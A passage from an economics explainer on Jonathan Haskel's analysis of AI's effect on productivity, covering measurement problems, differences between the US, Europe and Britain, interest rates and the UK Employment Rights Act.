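Haskel answers the comparison with steam well, because software was already a large industry when modern AI arrived, but his answer on complementary innovation is weaker. The existing software industry can bring AI to a firm quickly, but the dip in the J-curve comes from reorganising the firm around it. The insurer in the example could install its AI in an afternoon and still need ten people for a year to redesign the claims department.

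His co-authors acknowledge this. In *Discussion of “Is Generative AI coming for intangibles?”*, Jona-Lasinio (2026) says that full-scale deployment remains limited, and lists high implementation costs, barriers inside firms and too little change in management as reasons for slow adoption. In their April 2026 draft, Bontadini and colleagues say that firms need to redesign their processes, develop skills specific to their business and find new uses for AI before it becomes fully productive. They find that much of the recent rise in digital capital's share of US income came in the software industries, and that the share rose only modestly elsewhere.

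Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February that a Stanford economist thought US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the country was moving into the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Before the official figures came out, *The Economist* estimated 2025 growth at 1.9%, just below the long-run average. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, reported that growth slowed in the first quarter of 2026. A year or two of data is too little to show where an economy is on the curve, particularly when the curve itself comes from errors in the data.

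### What the statistics miss

Cloud computing makes it hard to see which industries are using AI. When a law firm buys a server, statisticians count it as an investment and add it to the firm's capital. If the firm instead pays for each use of an AI model in the cloud, they usually record the payment as a running cost and count the capital at the cloud company. Bontadini and colleagues argue in the April draft that this makes the law firm seem to use less capital than it does, and can make its total factor productivity look too low while its use of AI is growing quickly.

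Much of this error cancels out across the whole economy, since a cost to the law firm is income to the cloud company. It matters more for the finding that gains are concentrated in software. When Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments back as a form of capital income, other industries appear further along in using digital technology. But the adjustment can't isolate AI, because the payments also cover ordinary storage and computing.

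Quality is harder to measure. The September 2025 paper gives the example of Microsoft 365, whose standard personal subscription had cost $70 a year since 2017. In January 2025, Microsoft began offering AI features for another $30. If statisticians treat the new $100 package as the same product, they will record a 43% price rise and no extra output. If they decide the AI features are worth exactly $30, they will record no price rise and 43% more output. Bontadini and colleagues say official statisticians urgently need to identify AI products and price them separately.

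Haskel told Robinson there was "a very real possibility" that AI would improve people's lives without the statistics capturing it well. In medicine, for instance, official figures may track the price of each pill and miss an improvement in treatment. This worry is reasonable, but it gives no estimate of the missing gains, and it would be a poor defence of a failed forecast.

In the April draft, Haskel and his co-authors try to build a price index for AI itself. They collected the prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026, and left two unusual ones out of the trend. To adjust for quality, they divided each price by the model's score on an index of AI capabilities. Prices fell by about 24.5% a year before this adjustment and 38.5% after it, though the plausible range for the adjusted figure runs from 14% to 56%. Haskel's web page about his AI research puts the quality-adjusted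 fall in AI service prices at about 30%. The method also assumes that a model with a 10% higher score is worth 10% more to its users, which may be far from true for a particular firm.

AI services made up about 6% of global software revenue in 2025, according to the draft, so even a 30% fall in their price would lower the average price of software by only about 2%. The effect will grow if AI gains a larger share of the market, as Bontadini and colleagues expect.

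Cheaper AI could also lead firms to replace workers. Bontadini and colleagues studied how firms in nine industries in 12 countries responded as computing and communications technology became cheaper over 1998-2007 and 2011-19. According to Haskel's summary, they found that this technology was not a close substitute for labour. They estimate that a 10% fall in its price raised its use relative to labour by only about 6%, so spending on it fell by about 4% relative to the wage bill.

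That is reassuring for workers but a problem for Haskel's long-run forecast, which holds intangible capital's share of income constant. If AI behaves like earlier computing, its share of income will shrink as it gets cheaper, and so will the use effect. In America, software capital's share has so far risen instead, from 4.9% of income in 2012-17 to 6.9% in 2017-24. The estimates also stop in 2019, before firms could buy software that writes reports or answers customers' complaints, so AI may replace labour more easily than earlier computers did.

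## Why does he expect less in Europe and Britain, and what should policy do?

The American software accounts run to 2024, but comparable European figures stop in 2019, so Bontadini and colleagues compared countries over two earlier periods, 2010-14 and 2015-19. They covered the United States, the United Kingdom and ten EU countries: Austria, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The gap they found between America and Europe is the main reason their long-run forecast is 1 percentage point a year for the United States and only 0.3 for Europe.

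### Software's contribution in America, Europe and Britain

| Percentage points a year | United States | Ten EU countries | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production effect, 2010-14 | 0.11 | 0.03 | below zero |
| Production effect, 2015-19 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Use effect, 2015-19 | 0.30 | about 0.15 | about 0.15 |
| Total, 2015-19 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Software's total contribution rose in all three economies between the two periods. In his ECB talk, Haskel put the American use effect in 2010-14 at 0.17 points, using earlier data and a narrower group of industries.

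The British figures are unreliable. Bontadini and colleagues give the UK total for 2015-19 as 0.28 in one passage and 0.11 in another. The larger number fits the separate production and use effects they describe. But they also write that a narrower definition of the software industries gives Britain a "higher" production effect of 0.09, which implies an original figure below 0.09, not 0.14. A single outlier also distorts the British data for 2010-14. The use effect, which was about half the American one, is safer to rely on.

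The American lead looks smaller than it was because countries record software research differently. European statisticians count it as software, while American statisticians count it with other business research. The use effects in the table therefore include software research for Europe but not for the United States. In the more detailed accounts for 2017-24, it supplied about half of the American use effect.

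In February 2026, Haskel told Robinson that Europe gets little production effect because its production of software is "just much smaller", so "all that's left for us is the use effect". A country that makes little software gains little when programmers become more efficient, though its other firms can still benefit from using the software. If a German parts maker licenses an American design program, its engineers may produce more per hour, but the gain from writing the program more efficiently is recorded in the American national accounts.

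But size explains less of the gap than Haskel suggested. In 2010-14 the software industries produced about 5% of output in the EU group, and the American figures imply a similar share. The big difference was in total factor productivity, which grew by 2.2% a year in the American software industries and 0.5% in the European ones. If it had grown as fast in Europe as in America, Europe's production effect would have been 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.11 percentage points, the same as America's. Europe's use effect was smaller mostly because its firms added software capital more slowly.

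In the long-run forecast, too, Europe would gain more from faster improvement in its existing software sector than from enlarging it. If Europe kept its assumed 10% upstream share but had the American productivity advantage of 2.5 points, its gain would rise from 0.27 to 0.67 points a year. If it had the American share of 15% but kept its own advantage of 1 point, its gain would rise only to 0.40.

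The forecast may be too low for manufacturing. Europe uses more robots than the United States, especially in German factories, and Bontadini and colleagues cite research that finds robots and AI complement each other, but they leave this effect out of their calculation. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, is slightly more optimistic. He said in March 2026 that AI could add more than 4 percentage points to euro area productivity growth over a decade, according to Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026). If that is a total for the decade, it comes to about 0.4 points a year.

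Europe was already behind before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Haskel and his co-authors note in their September 2025 paper, though some people blame its position on data regulation. They mention research linking the GDPR with lower venture investment in technology, but say "doubtless there is more to this story". Their own accounts support this, since they show a gap in 2010-14 and the GDPR took effect only in 2018. The regulation could still have made things worse afterwards, but data ending in 2019 can hardly show whether it did.

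### The British puzzle

Britain doesn't fit Haskel's explanation for the rest of Europe. He told Robinson that Britain's software sector is between America's and Europe's in size, "but it does seem ... we're not getting much use out of it". In the accounts, the software industries produced nearly 7% of British output, although this figure includes film and broadcasting. Yet Britain's use effect was no larger than the EU's.

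One likely reason is that British firms buy and write less software than American firms. In his 2024 interview with the Society of Professional Economists, Haskel compared investment in Britain and the United States, using hardware and software as a rough guide to investment in AI. Bloomberg (2024) reported that American software investment doubled to 4% of GDP between 2015 and 2023, while British software investment stayed around 2%. Haskel said the two countries had been quite similar until the pandemic, after which British software investment flattened and American investment "absolutely shot up". The United States had been pulling ahead in hardware for years.

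This helps explain the weak use effect, because software capital grows slowly when investment is flat. But it doesn't explain why British firms invest so little when they have so many software companies nearby. Some of those companies may mainly serve foreign customers. Bontadini and colleagues note that British research figures include research that foreign companies fund, such as Google's heavy spending on DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London. If DeepMind improves a product that Google sells worldwide, most of the use will be outside Britain.

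Haskel was hopeful about Britain in 2024. He said AI might recommend promising combinations of drugs to pharmaceutical companies, which he already called "innovation in the process of innovation". If that happened, he thought, Britain would have a real productivity boom that "might take us back to 2%" growth. The International Monetary Fund had predicted that AI could raise British productivity by 0.9% to 1.5% a year, well above its global estimate. Haskel's group has a forecast for Europe but no separate one for Britain.

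More recent industry data offer mixed evidence on the puzzle. In August 2026, Bank of England economist Batten compared British industries' contributions to growth in output per hour in 2010-19 and 2023-25. Her study, *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive*, appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where staff give their own views. The contribution of computer programming and consultancy rose from 0.01 to 0.10 percentage points a year. Information services, which had reduced growth before the pandemic, added 0.06 points.

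That is good evidence that the industries supplying AI have become more important to British productivity growth. It doesn't measure Haskel's production effect, because output per hour can also rise when an industry acquires more capital. It also doesn't separate AI from the industries' other work.

Batten found less evidence of gains among AI's users. Administrative and support services made the second-largest contribution to productivity growth in 2023-25, and the office and business services within that group had previously held growth back. AI can do much of this work, so it may partly explain the improvement. But finance, a large industry that uses a lot of AI, reduced productivity growth. Batten suggests statisticians may be mismeasuring its output, or other problems may be hiding a gain from AI.

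Across all industries, those that adopted more AI tended to increase their contribution more. The relationship explained only about a tenth of the variation, and if there were no real connection, a pattern this strong would appear by chance about 6.5% of the time. Batten presents it as a correlation. Her results weaken Haskel's claim that Britain gets little use out of its software, since there are now some signs of a gain, but there is still no clear benefit from AI in most British industries.

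### What Haskel expects in the next few years

Haskel is confident that AI will spread, but he thinks British firms may be expecting too much too soon. Firms surveyed by the Bank of England in early 2026 expected AI to raise their productivity by 0.6% a year over the next three years. Haskel told Robinson that the Bank was right to allow for some gain from AI, but that 0.6% "is really a lot".

That would be a lot for Britain, where the Bank expected in February 2026 that potential productivity growth would rise from 0.5% in 2024-25 to only 0.8% by 2028. Executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected slightly less than the British firms did, at 1.4% over three years, or a little under 0.5% a year.

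The results so far support Haskel's caution. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) quotes the Bank's November 2026 Monetary Policy Report, in which firms estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5% over the past three years. The Bank converted this to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. AI's annual contribution would have to at least triple to reach 0.6 percentage points. This could happen as firms finish reorganising. However, both surveys rely on firms' judgements of their own productivity, and firms may be better at remembering small gains than at predicting large ones.

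Haskel also expects the immediate effect on inflation to be small. Food and rents have large weights in the price index, and AI affects them less than it affects software or banking. If AI slowed price rises by 1 percentage point across a fifth of household spending, overall inflation would fall by only 0.2 points. He adds that even this effect would be hard to measure.

### Would an AI boom justify lower interest rates?

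Many people think an AI boom should let central banks cut interest rates. Haskel told Robinson that this had become a big question in America "with Kevin Warsh as the new boss" at the Federal Reserve. The argument starts from potential output, the amount an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. Suppose AI raises potential output from 100 to 102 and spending stays at 100. Firms now have spare capacity, which tends to hold down prices, so the central bank can cut rates to encourage more spending.

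Haskel answers that spending won't stay at 100. In the Bank of England's models, households notice that productivity is rising and expect to be richer, so they spend more now and spending also rises to 102. That removes the spare capacity and the reason for a cut. He said he would bet that the Federal Reserve's model gives the same result.

Timing could reverse the usual conclusion. If households spend in advance, so that spending reaches 102 while potential output is still 101, inflation will tend to rise and the central bank may need higher rates for a while. Haskel didn't take the argument this far in the interview.

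His answer depends on households being forward-looking, as the models assume. They have to believe in the gains, expect a share of them and be able to spend before the money arrives. A family that can't borrow has to wait for a pay rise. A worker who fears losing a job to AI may save more. Spending will then lag behind potential output, and lower rates may make sense. Haskel's argument shows that higher productivity doesn't automatically justify a rate cut, but it doesn't settle what a central bank should do in a particular year.

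In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, whereas executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7%. Optimistic employees are more likely to spend, which helps Haskel's case, but they may change their minds if the executives turn out to be right.

Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025), in *AI News Shocks, Patents*, found that good news about AI led to lasting increases in output, investment, wages and hours worked, and to lower unemployment. Higher wages and investment bring more spending, so the result fits Haskel's view that demand rises with potential output. But consumers may be spending their higher wages, so the result doesn't show that they spend because they expect to be richer.

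AI could also push interest rates up if companies compete for money to build data centres. Haskel doubts this would last. High-tech chips may be scarce for a while, but he thinks the supply of capital can grow over the medium term, so investors need not demand permanently higher returns.

### His older proposals about intangible investment

Haskel's list of his AI work contains papers and talks on measurement, productivity and jobs, but no policy programme for AI. The closest thing to one is his group's call for better price statistics. Most of his policy proposals concern intangible investment in general, and some predate the current AI boom. In *Restarting the Future* (2022), he and Westlake called for changes to finance, planning, intellectual property and public research.

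Haskel gave a short version of this agenda in March 2025 at an Institute for Fiscal Studies conference in London. In his slides, *Raising UK Productivity* (Haskel, 2025), he matched policies to the four properties of intangible assets. One property is scalability. A taxi app can serve a whole city, while each cab carries one customer at a time. Because a scalable product can let one company dominate its market, he wants markets to stay open to new competitors.

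Sunk costs are a reason to change how investment is financed. Unlike a bank, a venture capital fund doesn't need collateral, because it owns part of the company and gains if the project succeeds. Haskel's list includes venture capital and pension funds as sources of money, the costs of entering and leaving a market, and uncertainty, which became central to his argument about employment law later that year.

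He lists intellectual property and science funding as policies to address spillovers. A patent lets a company keep more of the gain from its research, while public money can support research that no company would pay for. To encourage synergies, he suggests planning reform, because people with different skills and ideas gain from working near one another. If a successful city doesn't build enough homes and offices, some of these people will have to go elsewhere.

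Policies for spillovers and synergies can conflict. Haskel's example of synergy is the EpiPen, which combines adrenaline with an injector design, a brand and training. Strong patents encourage firms to develop each part, but if several firms own the parts, any of them could block the combination. The same conflict could arise over software and data, so a proposal to reform intellectual property for AI is incomplete until policymakers decide whether to strengthen or weaken protection.

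### The dispute over the Employment Rights Act

Haskel's most specific recent criticism of British policy also concerns intangible investment rather than AI. In May 2025, according to Robinson's *Employment Law Hit To UK Productivity*, he said the government's Employment Rights Bill might already be reducing productivity growth, though Parliament had not yet passed it. That September, Haskel (2025) explained why in *Will the Employment Rights Bill help or hurt growth*, distinguishing two effects on investment.

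Stronger employment rights can make workers more expensive, which gives firms a reason to invest in capital instead. But if firms don't know how courts will interpret the new rights, they may delay investment they can't reverse.

Suppose a company could spend £1 million on software and training. The project will bring in £1.5 million if courts read the law narrowly and £0.7 million if they read it broadly, and each outcome is equally likely. Investing now gives an average profit of £100,000. If the company waits for the ruling, it can invest only if the courts read the law narrowly, and its average profit is £250,000, ignoring any losses from the delay. The company therefore does better to postpone the project, even though it looks profitable today. If the company could resell everything for £1 million after a broad ruling, it would gain nothing by waiting.

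Haskel therefore expects intangible investment to suffer most. British Airways can sell its planes but would struggle to sell its brand. Nokia wrote off about $5 billion of software investment when the market for its phones collapsed. Haskel also pointed to court backlogs of more than a year and to Brexit. He and Josh Martin found that business investment stopped growing for years after the 2016 referendum.

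He supported the argument with a graph showing that countries with stricter employment rules had less intangible investment. The graph can't show that the rules caused the difference, because the countries also differ in their industries, taxes and education. His theory also predicts a delay that should end once courts have settled the main questions, so a lasting fall in investment would need another cause, such as rules that make it permanently costly to reorganise a workforce.

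The Bill became the Employment Rights Act on 18 December 2025, and its measures take effect in stages. Under the old law, workers gained protection from unfair dismissal after two years in the job. The version Haskel criticised would have protected them from their first day, but Parliament later changed this to six months, which should reduce some of the uncertainty about new recruits. But the Act also removes the limit on compensation for unfair dismissal, which makes the cost of losing a case harder to predict.

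The UK government's *Employment Rights Act 2025 Economic Analysis* (2026) estimates that the Act will directly cost business £1 billion a year and is likely to raise GDP by 0.04%. Officials argue that better conditions will make workers healthier and more productive. Haskel doubted this in his September post, because employers may respond to a new right by cutting something else. For instance, the retailer Next stopped paying for rest breaks after the minimum wage came in.

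Carter, Deakin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the legal and economic implications of the Employment Rights Act 2025*, used 50 years of British data to estimate that the Act would raise employment by around 0.1%. One of them works for the government department responsible for business. Other economists are less hopeful. The Resolution Foundation, announcing its report *Low Pay Britain 2025* in *New employment protections will improve workers’ wellbeing*, added in the headline that the protections "won't make any difference to economic growth". The economist Nye Cominetti thought the Bill would probably have a negative effect, according to MNI's *UK Employment Law Tightens As Jobs Data Ease*.

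These replies mostly concern jobs or total output, so they don't test Haskel's claim about intangible investment. He hasn't estimated the size of the effect either. In *How important are intangibles in accounting for productivity growth?*, he argued that the Bill would weaken the main source of British productivity growth. Intangible capital deepening added 0.3 percentage points a year in van Ark and colleagues' British accounts for 2011-19. If it still adds that much and the Act slowed it by a tenth, annual productivity growth would be 0.03 points lower. If that continued, the accumulated loss would outweigh the government's estimated gain within two years. If the uncertainty cleared quickly, the loss might be too small to find in the data.
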